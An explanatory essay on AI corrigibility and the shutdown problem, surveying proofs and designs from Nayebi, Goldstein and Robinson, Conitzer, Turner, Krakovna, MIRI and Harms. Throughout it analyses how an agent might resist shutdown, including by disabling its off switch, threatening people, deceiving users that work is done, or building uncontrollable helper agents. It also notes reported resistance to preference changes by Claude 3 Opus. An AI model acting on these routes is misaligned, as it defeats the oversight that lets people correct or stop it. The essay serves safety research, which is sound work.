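The proof relies on Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. No program can solve it in every case. For any program P, Nayebi constructs an agent that does nothing while it simulates P, and misbehaves if P stops. A checker that could tell whether any such agent would ever misbehave could solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can consult the records of proposed oversight methods, such as debates between AIs.

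People may still be able to verify a particular agent, especially one they have built to be simple. They can also limit the check to a fixed number of steps. Nayebi shows that a program can then test an agent efficiently by running it many times, adding random noise to each result to protect private data. The agent passes if the average of these results is below one quarter, so an agent that misbehaves in one run out of a thousand could pass.

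The length of a bounded job is a natural choice for how many steps the checker should examine, but a modified agent could wait until after the last one to misbehave.

### When obedience decides everything

Strict priority can leave the task with no influence at all. Suppose a robot compares two plans, again with invented numbers:

| Plan | Chance of obeying a later shutdown order | Value of the task |
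|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee | 0.999998 | 10 |
| Stay beside the charger | 0.999999 | 0 |

The robot might be slightly more likely to miss an order while it is away from its charger. If obedience comes strictly first, a difference of one in a million is enough to keep it from leaving. It might also keep checking its receiver instead of staying idle, to raise its chance of obeying a little further. The task would affect its choice only if two plans gave exactly the same chance of obedience, which would rarely happen.

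Benavoli and colleagues discuss this difficulty for the rule "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so a robot that put this rule first might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. They consider shutdown easier to handle because the instruction is relatively clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as when a qualified pilot is ready to take over if an aeroplane's autopilot shuts down. Such preparations make stopping safer, but plans can still differ in how likely they are to end in obedience. The difficulty doesn't arise in their model because each action determines with certainty whether the robot shuts down, so all obedient actions tie on the shutdown goal.

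Nayebi partly avoids the problem by scoring deference according to what the agent does. Waiting for approval always earns the full score, however likely the agent is to obey later orders. But the switch and impact objectives still depend on predictions. The proof assumes that waiting never disables the switch and that impact penalties have a minimum size. If that minimum were −0.01 instead of −0.5, the low-impact weight in the example would have to exceed 2,000 instead of 40. If penalties could be arbitrarily small, no finite weight would be enough.

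For a bounded job, finite weights offer a compromise. If the whole job is worth at most 10 and obedience is worth 10,000, the robot will accept at most a one-in-a-thousand reduction in its chance of obeying to do the job. It will still fetch the coffee if that reduces the chance by one in a million, because the expected loss is only 0.01. With an endless series of jobs, the robot could accept a small reduction for each one until little chance of obedience was left. Limiting the job prevents this, but the designer still has to decide how much risk of disobedience the job is worth.

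### Agents whose only goal is to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its developers place obstacles between the AI and its off switch, and remove them once the AI has done enough useful work. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. The AI would have to work for access unless it learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and shut itself down.

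Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits for this design:

- **Shutdown is easier to specify than human values.** Developers could define it as computer use falling below a certain level, and reward the AI in training for pressing a shutdown button.
- **The AI has less reason to keep acting after it succeeds.** An AI told to make at least a thousand paperclips might make a million to be sure, since it could always have miscounted. An AI that has shut down can't take further precautions.
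- **Dangerous abilities trigger shutdown.** The off switch works as a tripwire, and the AI has a reason to set it off rather than avoid it.

Training could still produce the wrong goal. Goldstein and Robinson point out that the AI might come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, and then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. If it wanted only a temporary shutdown, it might first set up defences against people disabling it permanently. The tripwire also fails if the AI secretly has another goal and behaves well only until its developers release it.

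### Threats and misbehaviour

The 2015 paper's theorem on excessive shutdown payoffs points to a more direct problem. An agent that values shutdown highly enough will manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson present this as a dilemma in which either the AI does harm to get itself shut down, or people shut it down so often that it is of little use.

They reply that people can learn from such failures because the AI is off afterwards. In their example, an AI meant to make cute animal pictures produces disturbing ones instead so that somebody will switch it off. Its developers can then change the next version so that misbehaving is a worse route to shutdown than working. One option is to shut it down slowly, reducing its computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone but is not quite off.

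This works for disturbing pictures, but not if the first misbehaviour does permanent damage. People could avoid the damage by giving in to any threat, since the AI demands only to be switched off. But if they always gave in, the AI could reach its goal most quickly by making a threat, and it would never do its job. A slow shutdown makes threats less rewarding, but the AI might respond with a worse threat before it loses the ability to act.

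Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to test the process before building AIs with other goals. This would spare users from manipulation, but they acknowledge that the released AIs would lack the tripwire.

Goldstein and Robinson concede that shutdown-seeking AIs may not be corrigible. Such an AI might resist having its goal changed, because the change would make it less likely to shut down. They also expect that if it built other machines, it would make them safe, for the same reasons that people want safe AI. That is doubtful, because an AI that wants only to be off has no reason to care what its machines do afterwards.

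### Shutdown first and the task second

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) gives the AI a task as a secondary goal, to pursue if it cannot shut itself down. The AI runs inside two sandboxes, which are nested barriers around a computer system. The outer barrier is as strong as possible. The inner one is weak enough for any AI with worrying abilities to break through, and a simple shutdown button lies just beyond it. Developers could also set up a website that triggers shutdown when the AI visits it, so that an AI that gained free access to the internet could shut itself down immediately.

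Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody using this method would ever build a dangerous AI, under four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is enough to break through the inner barrier.
2. Developers will test an AI with abilities between the two before they build the dangerous one.
3. That AI will immediately break through and press the button.
4. People will then stop building stronger AIs.

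The conclusion follows because the third assumption provides a warning before the dangerous AI exists and the fourth ensures that people act on it. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and uses them to show where the method could fail. For example, developers might not recognise a dangerous ability, or might strengthen the inner barrier and start the AI again.

The AI might also shut down in a harmful way. Conitzer warns that it could blow up the world to make sure it was off, or first make large changes to prepare for its shutdown. It might stay on to help similar AIs shut down, because under evidential decision theory, helping them would be good evidence that they would help it in return. He also worries that people could come to depend on an AI that one day found a way to switch itself off.

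An AI that puts shutdown first might spend all its time trying to escape instead of working. Conitzer replies that developers should be able to make giving up and doing the task the AI's best decision after a short attempt. But if shutdown strictly outranks every other goal, even a tiny chance that another attempt would succeed outweighs the whole task. The AI would start work only if further attempts had no chance of success, or if working offered the best chance of being switched off.

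A task-limited AI could offer that chance, since its job has a definite end, when its users can switch it off. But an AI that works only to be switched off needs its users to believe that the job is finished, whether or not it is. If deceiving them is easier than doing the work, it has a reason to deceive them. Its users would still need a reliable way to tell whether it had done what they asked.

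## Whether a limited task removes the reason to resist

The designs described so far all add something to an agent's preferences or training to make it accept shutdown. A limited task might make some of this unnecessary, because an agent with only a small job has less to lose if somebody stops it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals but does not specify which ones, so it leaves open whether limited tasks are included. Later theorems count the goals that favour staying on.

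### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number. As in Nayebi's proof, γ measures how much a later reward counts compared with a present one. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues ask what the optimal policies for most reward functions have in common.

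*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the reasoning with Pac-Man. In the example, the player can be killed by a nearby ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Value of dying | Value of the cherry | Value of the apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dying |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dying |
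| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six arrangements favour survival, because the player can reach two of the outcomes only by staying alive. The same is true of any three different values.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited run, which corresponds to γ = 1. For any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour ending up in other states as favour shutdown. The agent can never leave shutdown to reach those other states, so optimal policies tend to avoid it altogether.

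The word "tend" depends on counting every rearrangement equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to write some reward functions than others and usually try to write good ones, but they say it may still be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. They also caution that real environments are only partly observable and that trained agents rarely behave optimally, so the theorem does not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

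An agent with a limited goal can still have a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent could end up in any of 1,000 states, one of which is immediate shutdown, and its goal is to reach one particular state. Of the 1,000 possible goals of this kind, 999 require it to stay on at first. However, the theorem does not imply that the agent has a reason to stay on after it has succeeded. A robot whose goal is to have coffee delivered could be shut down after the delivery and still meet its goal, because being off with the coffee delivered is a different state from being off without it.

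Even in these models, optimal agents do not always seek power, which Turner and colleagues define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which an agent can move to a position with a power of 3/4 or one with a power of 2/3. Moving to the more powerful position is optimal in only a third of cases, because it is a detour. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power. It argues that such results predict more about agents with a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A task-limited AI whose builders have restricted its abilities should seldom have that chance, so the results predict less about its behavior.

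### Agents that do not maximise

Giving up maximisation does not by itself change how many utility functions favour each kind of outcome. Turner and Tadepalli consider any decision rule with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. They call a rule retargetable if, whenever a setting leads the agent to choose one kind of outcome, several rearrangements of that setting lead it to choose another kind. If there are always n different rearrangements that do this, then at least n times as many settings favour the second kind of outcome.

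The theorem covers agents that choose the worst outcome instead of the best, agents that merely choose better outcomes more often, and agents that pick a few options at random and take the best of them. It does not apply to a player that runs into the ghost whatever its setting, because that player is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that useful general AI would be retargetable, because people could direct it to many different tasks. An AI that takes orders is especially retargetable, since each order changes its aim. However, the theorem weights all possible orders equally, while people give only some of them. Turner and Tadepalli also say their results are not worrying if the AI shares human interests, and are less worrying if a change of setting redirects its immediate actions but not the final outcome.

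Whether an agent resists shutdown also depends on its ability. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, an early learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, so changing its reward could not make it go elsewhere. Go-Explore, a better explorer, can reach the rest of the level, where most of the rewards it might pursue lie. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, meaning that changing their rewards can redirect them to more outcomes. If so, developers can infer little about a stronger agent from a weak agent that has the same instructions and never resists shutdown.

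### Goals learned in training

Training rules out many reward functions, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals under which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. More than one goal usually fits that behaviour. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

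Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and from which it cannot return to any state it knows from training. Swapping rewards among the new states doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can revisit some of the other new states and collect their rewards repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the shutdown reward with that of one of these states produces a goal under which the agent does better by continuing.

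With n states of this kind, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent if n is 9. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown by assuming that training is equally likely to pick any of the compatible goals. They also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent cares enough about later rewards.

A bounded task is supposed to give a reward only once, so the argument from repeated rewards does not apply to an agent that has learned exactly that task. But training on a limited task need not produce a limited goal. If a robot had time to deliver only one coffee in each training session, "deliver one coffee" and "deliver as many coffees as possible" would both fit its training.

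Thorstad objects to the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. In his example of the albino snake, this assumption would mean that each additional option, such as killing the snake or using it to scare children, makes an AI less likely to walk away. He argues that an AI may recognise a shutdown request in a new situation, just as it can recognise a new case of theft.

The objection shows that n/(n + 1) should not be treated as a probability. Thorstad also notes that "equally likely" has no obvious meaning when there are infinitely many reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among the simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax, and do not argue that situations like theirs are common. Thorstad accepts the more modest worry that AI systems get too little experience of shutdown requests in training.

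His objection does not show that a well-trained agent lacks a reason to resist shutdown. If training works perfectly and the agent learns the one bounded task its developers intended, whether it gains by resisting depends only on that task.

### The stake in one bounded task

Let the task be worth 1 if the agent finishes it and 0 otherwise, with nothing extra for doing it faster or better. The agent finishes with probability p if nobody stops it. The chance that somebody presses the shutdown button first is g if the agent leaves the button alone, and f, which is lower, if it interferes. Interfering costs the agent c, measured on the same scale as the task. The two expected utilities are

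leave the button alone: (1 − g)p

interfere: (1 − f)p − c

so interfering pays if

c < (g − f)p.

With p = 0.95, g = 0.05 and f = 0.01, leaving the button alone is worth 0.9025 and interfering is worth 0.9405 − c. The agent interferes if c, the deduction for interfering, is less than 0.038.

The limit rises in proportion to the project's value. If success were worth 1,000, the agent would accept any loss below 38 to interfere. A small stake therefore makes other safeguards more effective. For example, a fixed penalty of 0.05 for touching the button would deter the agent with the bounded task but not the one with the large project. However, the limit stays above zero for any task worth doing, so without such a safeguard the agent will interfere if the loss is small enough.

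The advantage also depends on the agent caring about something besides its task. If it doesn't, all it can lose by interfering is some of its chance of success, and the value of the task doesn't affect its choice. With the same figures, the agent would accept a fall in p from 0.95 to about 0.912 to make a press less likely, whether the task was worth 1 or 1,000.

For such an agent, the length of the job matters more than its value. Suppose the button has a 1 per cent chance of being pressed each hour, interfering lowers that chance to 0.2 per cent, and the agent succeeds only if it is still running when the job ends.

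| Length of the job | Chance of a press if the agent leaves the button alone | Chance of a press if it interferes | Largest share of p it would give up to interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 100 hours | 63.4% | 18.1% | 55.3% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.996% | 86.5% | 99.97% |

This favours short tasks. An agent with a five-hour job will interfere with shutdown only if doing so barely affects its work, while one with a 1,000-hour job would sacrifice nearly everything else to interfere.

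The incentive ends when staying on can no longer improve the result. If s is the chance that the task will succeed if somebody switches the agent off now, the limit on c becomes (g − f)(p − s). At the start of the job s is 0, which gives the earlier formula. Suppose the agent has painted the car and is 99.9 per cent sure it did so correctly, but could raise this to 99.99 per cent by staying on to check. The limit is then 0.04 × 0.0009 = 0.000036. This incentive is very weak, but it is enough if interfering carries no penalty. The incentive disappears only when p and s are equal, and if shutdown would make success more likely, the agent has a reason to seek shutdown.

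Even when a task's reward is limited, the agent can thus always have a reason to make more certain that it succeeds. Arbital lists "mild optimization" among the open problems for task-directed AI. The aim is an AI that paints one car pink and then stops because it isn't trying very hard to maximise its score.

### Deadlines and short horizons

Once a task's deadline has passed, the agent no longer has an incentive to resist shutdown. If it gets credit only for a car that is pink by five o'clock, nothing that happens at six can affect its score. Before the deadline, the incentive depends on how the task is specified. An agent that gets credit for having painted the car has no reason to resist once the paint is dry, but one that gets credit if the car is pink at five o'clock has a reason to stay on and guard it until then.

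The earlier calculation still holds before the deadline. A tight deadline helps if interfering would make the agent late. If the agent has an hour to spare and can disable the button in a minute, the deadline makes no difference.

Instead of setting a deadline, designers could make the agent value later results less. Suppose that interfering delays the task by one step but has no other cost. It then pays only if

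γ(1 − f) > 1 − g.

With g = 0.05 and f = 0.01, the agent interferes only if γ is above about 0.96, so even moderate impatience is enough to prevent interference. But g is much higher when people are about to stop the agent, and impatience is then less effective. If g is 0.9 and interfering lowers the chance of a press to 0.1, the agent interferes whenever γ is above about 0.11.

The general theorems are also weaker for impatient agents. In Krakovna and Kramar's proof, a state counts against shutdown only if the agent expects to collect its reward more than once, after discounting. If the agent needs five steps to reach a state where it can remain, the discount factor γ must be above about 0.72 for that state to count. When γ = 0, the agent considers only the next state. Turner and colleagues point out that in this case, an action that keeps many options open is no more likely to be optimal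 than one that closes them off, provided every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution.

A short horizon removes the general tendency to stay on but not every reason to resist. An agent that cares only about the next state will still block the button if the state after blocking it scores higher. It would also be nearly useless for work that takes several steps, which is the trade-off with patience that Thornley's Third Theorem describes. Removing the incentive entirely this way would mean giving up most of the agent's competence.

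### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Arbital applies the word to bounded orders, but the agent in the calculation above had such an order and still gained by interfering. A satisficing agent chooses differently, accepting any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold it sets.

Let interfering cost 0.01, so that it is worth 0.9305 compared with 0.9025 for leaving the button alone.

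| Threshold | Plans that are good enough | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Both | Either |
| 0.92 | Only interfering | Interferes |
| 0.94 | Neither | Needs a separate instruction |

At the lowest threshold, the agent doesn't need to interfere, but nothing prevents it from doing so. Turner and Tadepalli model a satisficer that picks at random among the plans that are good enough. If nine out of ten of those plans involve interfering with the button, the satisficer interferes 90% of the time.

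In the Pac-Man example, a satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. In two of the six arrangements, dying is worth 0 and the player always survives. In the other four, the player survives half the time. Dying is never more likely than surviving, so satisficing weakens the tendency to stay alive without reversing it.

A designer could tell the agent to take the least intrusive plan that is good enough. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would then leave the button alone in ordinary circumstances. But leaving it alone is worth less as a press becomes more likely, which happens when people have a serious reason to stop the agent. Once the agent puts the chance of a press above about 47 per cent, leaving the button alone is worth less than 0.5, and interfering may be the only plan that still reaches the threshold.

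The agent has a reason to resist shutdown because the threshold applies to its chance of finishing the task. If it also counted an attempt cut short by its users as good enough, it wouldn't need to resist, though it would still be free to. Its designers would also have to ensure that it didn't prefer being shut down to doing the work, which is the old problem of setting the payoff for shutdown.

### Quantilisation

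Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser in 2016. It starts from a distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the actions a human worker might take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution.

Using a quantiliser limits how often the agent resists. Suppose human workers would disable the off switch in one job out of 100,000. A quantiliser that samples from the best 1 per cent of their behaviour will disable it in at most one job out of 1,000. It may well reach that limit, because disabling the switch raises the chance of success and so could rank near the top. At that rate, the chance that it disables the switch at least once in 1,000 separate jobs is about 63 per cent.

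The protection a quantiliser offers against resistance depends on the distribution it starts from. Turner and Tadepalli prove that a quantiliser which starts from a uniform distribution over the available outcomes has the same tendency as a maximiser to favour larger sets of outcomes. If half of all possible plans involve resisting, limiting the increase in their probability to a factor of 100 gives no protection. A distribution based on human behaviour is a better starting point, since most workers stop when told to. It must then describe what workers do after an order to stop, not just what they do on an ordinary day.

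The agent must also choose its whole plan at once. If it instead samples from the best tenth of the distribution separately for each of five steps, the probability of a particular sequence can increase tenfold at each step, or 100,000-fold in all. That would be enough to turn the workers' one-in-100,000 chance of disabling the switch into a certainty. A bounded task helps because a short job is easier to plan as a whole.

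Quantilisation therefore makes resistance rarer without changing the agent's reason to resist. The agent still ranks a plan that includes disabling the switch above the same plan without that step. A smaller q makes the agent better at its task but also weakens the guarantee.

### Low impact

Low impact is the requirement that an AI do its task while changing as little else as possible. To measure change, designers need a baseline to compare the result with. They could use the world as it was when the AI started, as it would have been if the AI had never acted, or as it would be if the AI did nothing at the present step.

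They also need a measure of the difference. In 2020, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published a method called attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent a list of other goals and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. In simplified form, with n other goals, the penalty for action a is

penalty(a) = (λ/n) × Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)|.

Here Q_i(a) is how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a, Q_i(nothing) is how well it could achieve it after doing nothing at this step, and λ is the penalty's weight. Nayebi's low-impact objective uses the same idea.

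Under this measure, resisting shutdown counts as impact. Suppose the agent could score 1 on every other goal if it stays on, and 0 if somebody switches it off. With the earlier probabilities, its expected score on each of these goals is 0.95 if it leaves the button alone and 0.99 if it interferes. The penalty for interfering is 0.04λ, and the gain for the task is 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038. If λ is above 0.95, the agent leaves the button alone even when interfering has no other downside.

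The same weight works however likely a press is. If g is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the penalty is 0.8λ and the gain is 0.76, so λ must again exceed 0.95. This is an advantage over impatience and satisficing, which fail when people are about to press the button. The measure also discourages the agent from provoking a press, because that would lower what it could achieve. But like Nayebi's switch objective, it discourages the agent from repairing a broken button.

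The weight can't be too large, because the task itself has some impact. If painting the car uses time and materials that lower the agent's score on each of the other goals by 0.1, the penalty for the job is 0.1λ, and the agent will refuse to do it if λ is above about 9. That leaves a wide range of workable weights. Low impact suits large tasks less well. If a job changed those scores by 0.95 or more, no weight would make the agent both do the job and leave the button alone.

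#### How the baseline can reverse the result

The calculation compared each action with doing nothing at the present step. Suppose the baseline is instead the world at the start, when the agent was running and could achieve 1 on every other goal. Leaving the button alone lowers this to 0.95, a change of 0.05, while interfering keeps it at 0.99, a change of 0.01. Shutdown itself now counts as impact, so the penalty meant to make the agent cautious is 0.04λ lower if the agent prevents shutdown, which adds to its reason to resist.

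An agent that compares the result with a world in which it had never acted can have the same problem. People usually press the shutdown button because of something the agent has done. If it had stayed idle, they would have had no reason to press the button, so the agent would again count being switched off as a departure from the baseline.

A comment on Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI warns that an agent with a naive low-impact goal would end up arranging the whole universe to minimise "impact". After painting a car, the agent might keep working to cancel every consequence, for instance by preventing the neighbours from noticing the new colour. It would then have a reason to stay on long after finishing the task.

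#### Acting through a subagent

Even with a suitable baseline, attainable utility preservation penalizes only changes in what the agent itself could achieve. The agent can avoid the penalty by building a second machine to do the work, provided the machine leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged.

For example, the agent could build a helper that paints the car, replaces the paint it uses, and ignores all instructions, including those from the agent. If the helper obeyed the agent, the agent could achieve more on its other goals and would be penalized for it. Because the helper ignores it, the agent can achieve exactly as much as before. The helper also doesn't protect the agent's shutdown button, so the chance that somebody switches the agent off doesn't change.

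Suppose the helper finishes the job with probability 0.95 whether or not the agent is still running. The expected value of the task rises from 0.9025 to 0.95, a gain of 0.0475. If building the helper subtracts 0.02 and the impact penalty is 0, the agent's net gain is 0.0275 for any value of λ. People can then switch off the agent without resistance, but the work continues and the helper may have no off switch.

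Relative reachability, a related measure, is based on which states of the world the agent could still reach. Creating a helper that left all of those states within the agent's reach would avoid that penalty too. Designers could instead measure what people and other machines can achieve, but they would have to decide whose abilities count and which goals to include. They could also penalise the agent for creating other agents, but that requires a definition of "creating an agent", which Hudson's extension lacks.

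For a job such as painting a car, a designer might forbid the AI to build or program anything. The designer can't do that on a construction site, where writing software for other machines is part of the task.

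## The search for a general definition of corrigibility

The designs described so far each cover part of corrigibility, and several depend on definitions nobody has supplied, such as what counts as one agent creating another. A general definition of corrigibility would capture what the four traits on the 2015 list have in common. Designers could then work out how an AI should behave on a construction site without adding a new penalty for every gap they find. Researchers have been looking for a general definition for more than ten years, but no candidate is generally accepted.

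### Reports from the search

Soares and colleagues ended their 2015 paper without a proposal that met all five of their conditions. MIRI also held workshops on the problem with outside mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but "nobody came up with a really good idea". This account comes from MIRI's *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online resource for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

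The puzzle concerned an agent with two utility functions and a button that switches it from one to the other. MIRI wanted to describe an agent that would not try to control whether the button was pressed, would keep the switching code even if it could edit itself, and would build the same button into any robots it made. As with utility indifference, the attempts MIRI describes produce an agent that plans as if nobody could ever press the button.

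MIRI's researchers now regret presenting the shutdown problem as a choice between working and shutting down. They would prefer to call it the "preference-learning problem", because the shutdown button represents one more fact about what people want. An agent could avoid learning that fact properly by removing the mechanism that receives it, or by manipulating people into giving a convenient answer. It could also predict what it would eventually learn and ignore people in the meantime, which is the objection from fully updated deference.

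Later authors have not reported a breakthrough. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, wrote that corrigibility was, to their knowledge, still an open problem. Nayebi has since claimed provable corrigibility for an agent with five ranked objectives, but the guarantee for longer jobs requires a very impatient agent. Conitzer's 2026 proposal, which he calls "unorthodox", is to make shutdown the AI's main goal, and it does not rely on a general definition of corrigibility.

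### Why MIRI calls corrigibility "anti-natural"

MIRI argues that corrigibility is hard because it runs counter to the kind of reasoning that makes an AI capable. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), a LessWrong post, reprints the argument, and readers debate it in the comments. The argument relies partly on instrumental convergence, since most goals are easier to achieve if nobody changes them. It also relies on capable agents finding ways around obstacles that their programmers did not foresee. If an AI running a construction site learns to keep its cranes working when the power supply fails, the same skill would help it keep them working when the site manager cuts the power.

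Designers could add exceptions for when people are trying to correct the AI, but MIRI expects these to be fragile. It thinks trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible would probably ruin one or both qualities.

MIRI wants a general definition of corrigibility even if AI systems acquire the property mostly through training. Its researchers compare training without a definition to teaching addition from a few correct sums without knowing the general rule. The teacher would not know which other examples to give, or how to test whether the pupil had learned addition or something that merely resembled it.

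Another LessWrong post, *Simplifying Corrigibility*, argues that the diagnosis is too broad and that only overcoming resistance to shutdown is anti-natural. It treats caution about side effects as a separate problem, which designers could handle by ranking outcomes according to how similar they are to the starting state and how easily the agent could return to it. This would narrow the search, but it relies on impact measures, which have their own problems with baselines and subagents.

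The evidence from existing systems is also disputed. MIRI cites 2024 experiments in which the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, and says it had expected such behaviour for well over a decade. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* replies that later work found equally capable models that did not behave this way, and accuses MIRI of counting resistance as confirmation while dismissing contrary results because current models are not superintelligent. This is a reasonable criticism of how MIRI uses the experiments, but MIRI's main argument concerns more capable systems than anyone has tested.

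### An agent that regards itself as unfinished

Yudkowsky calls the central difficulty the "hard problem of corrigibility". Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that reasons about itself as its programmers would. The agent regards itself as incomplete and possibly flawed, and approves of outside efforts to complete and correct it. If it calculates that a drastic action has enormous utility, it suspects an error and asks before acting.

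The coffee robot calculated that it should disable its switch. An agent of the kind Yudkowsky describes would recognise that this plan would alarm its builders, and would treat the result as a possible sign of bad design. The same attitude would cover switches, successors and broken safeguards, so the agent would not need separate rules for each.

The robot in the off-switch game is uncertain about what people want, but it relies on its own method of learning this. Yudkowsky's agent would also have to doubt that method, and still be able to complete a task such as fetching coffee.

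In 2022, Yudkowsky tried listing principles instead. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he challenged readers to suggest some for a "Bounded Thing" that could carry out a single task or class of tasks without destroying the world. One reader produced fifteen in about 40 minutes, including penalties for acquiring resources and for reasoning too much. Christiano replied that a list was the wrong level of abstraction, and that designers needed to understand what makes a system corrigible.

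Christiano gave the example of a cleaner who breaks a valuable vase. The owner would most like to be told. Sweeping up the pieces in silence would earn a lower rating, and clumsily hiding the damage would earn an even lower one. But if the cleaner bought an identical vase and lied convincingly, the owner would give the highest rating. Honest behaviour and successful deception both score well, with poorly rated behaviour between them. Christiano concluded that the distinction between corrigible and incorrigible behaviour is probably sharp, even if people have only a vague idea of what it means to be informed and in control.

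However, he did not think anyone could yet write down a measure that separated the two kinds of behaviour. He also doubted that the poorly rated behaviour between them would reliably keep a system from moving from honesty to deception during training, because an agent able to deceive its user perfectly on the first attempt would never receive the low rating for a clumsy lie.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

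The main attempt at a positive account comes from Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI since 2017, who describes it as independent work that his colleagues do not necessarily endorse. Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, argues that corrigibility is one fairly simple idea that explains obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be shut down or changed. Under CAST ("Corrigibility as Singular Target"), the agent's only goal is to keep a designated person, its principal, able to correct it, and it does everything else because the principal asked.

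Harms makes corrigibility the agent's only goal because any other goal would give the agent a reason to resist correction. For example, a robot that cares about delivering parcels loses something when somebody stops it, while one that delivers them only because its principal wants it to can stop without giving up anything it cares about.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the idea to large AI models and shows how it differs from ordinary helpfulness. In one example, an agent finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door, because food can be warmed up later but spoiled food cannot be restored, and tells the principal in case the door was open for a reason. In another, the principal orders an agent to throw away all the food in a pantry, but the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms consider this a failure because the agent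 is pursuing something other than the principal's ability to direct it.

By the same reasoning, they consider an agent that refuses to write Holocaust denial not fully corrigible. They recognise the danger of misuse and call for technical limits on some harmful actions, whatever the principal orders. Those limits would have to come from outside the agent's goal, because giving the agent a second goal would bring back the conflict that CAST is meant to avoid.

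Harms hopes that a nearly corrigible agent would help people find and remove its remaining faults, so that small errors would shrink over time. He calls this an attractor basin, by analogy with a ball rolling towards the bottom of a bowl. In 2024, he was unsure whether this effect would outweigh the pressures that make corrigibility anti-natural. Writing as Raelifin, he also says that CAST does not by itself prevent designers from rewarding the wrong thing or an AI from learning the wrong lesson.

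The 2025 paper contains no experimental results. It describes plans to train models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and lists mathematical proofs of corrigibility as a long-term aim. In an October 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Harms said that effectively nobody was working full-time on corrigibility and that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal.

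### A minus sign in the formal measure

Harms also tried to express corrigibility as a quantity for the agent to maximise. He called it the principal's power and defined it using two sets of values, v and v′, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. In simplified form, it is

power = E[v(result if the principal has v′ but acts on v)] − E[v(result if the principal has v′ and acts on v′)].

Max Harms's formula measures how much better things go, judged by a set of values v, when the principal's actions express v instead of something else. An AI that ignored its principal would score 0. Harms expected the highest score to go to an AI that did what the principal's actions called for.

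To illustrate the problem, suppose the principal is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −100 whichever drink the principal wants. The AI can tell which one that is.

| What the AI does | First term | Second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serves tea | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Serves whatever the principal orders | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
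| Obeys an order that does not match what the principal wants, and ruins the world after one that does | −49.5 | −100 | 50.5 |

The formula subtracts the second term, so the AI gains by making that term as low as possible. In the second term, the principal always orders what they want, as people normally do. The AI with the highest score would therefore ruin the world almost every time somebody used it. A subtracted term also caused one of the failures of utility indifference.

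Harms published the measure in June 2024 and reported the error in November 2025, after another researcher asked him to work through a small problem. *0. CAST* now includes a note that the formalism "failed catastrophically". Harms considered dropping the subtracted term, but an AI might then gather power for itself whenever its orders were ambiguous. A more complicated version kept the minus sign and did not seem to capture what power means. He recommended abandoning the formula except as a warning.

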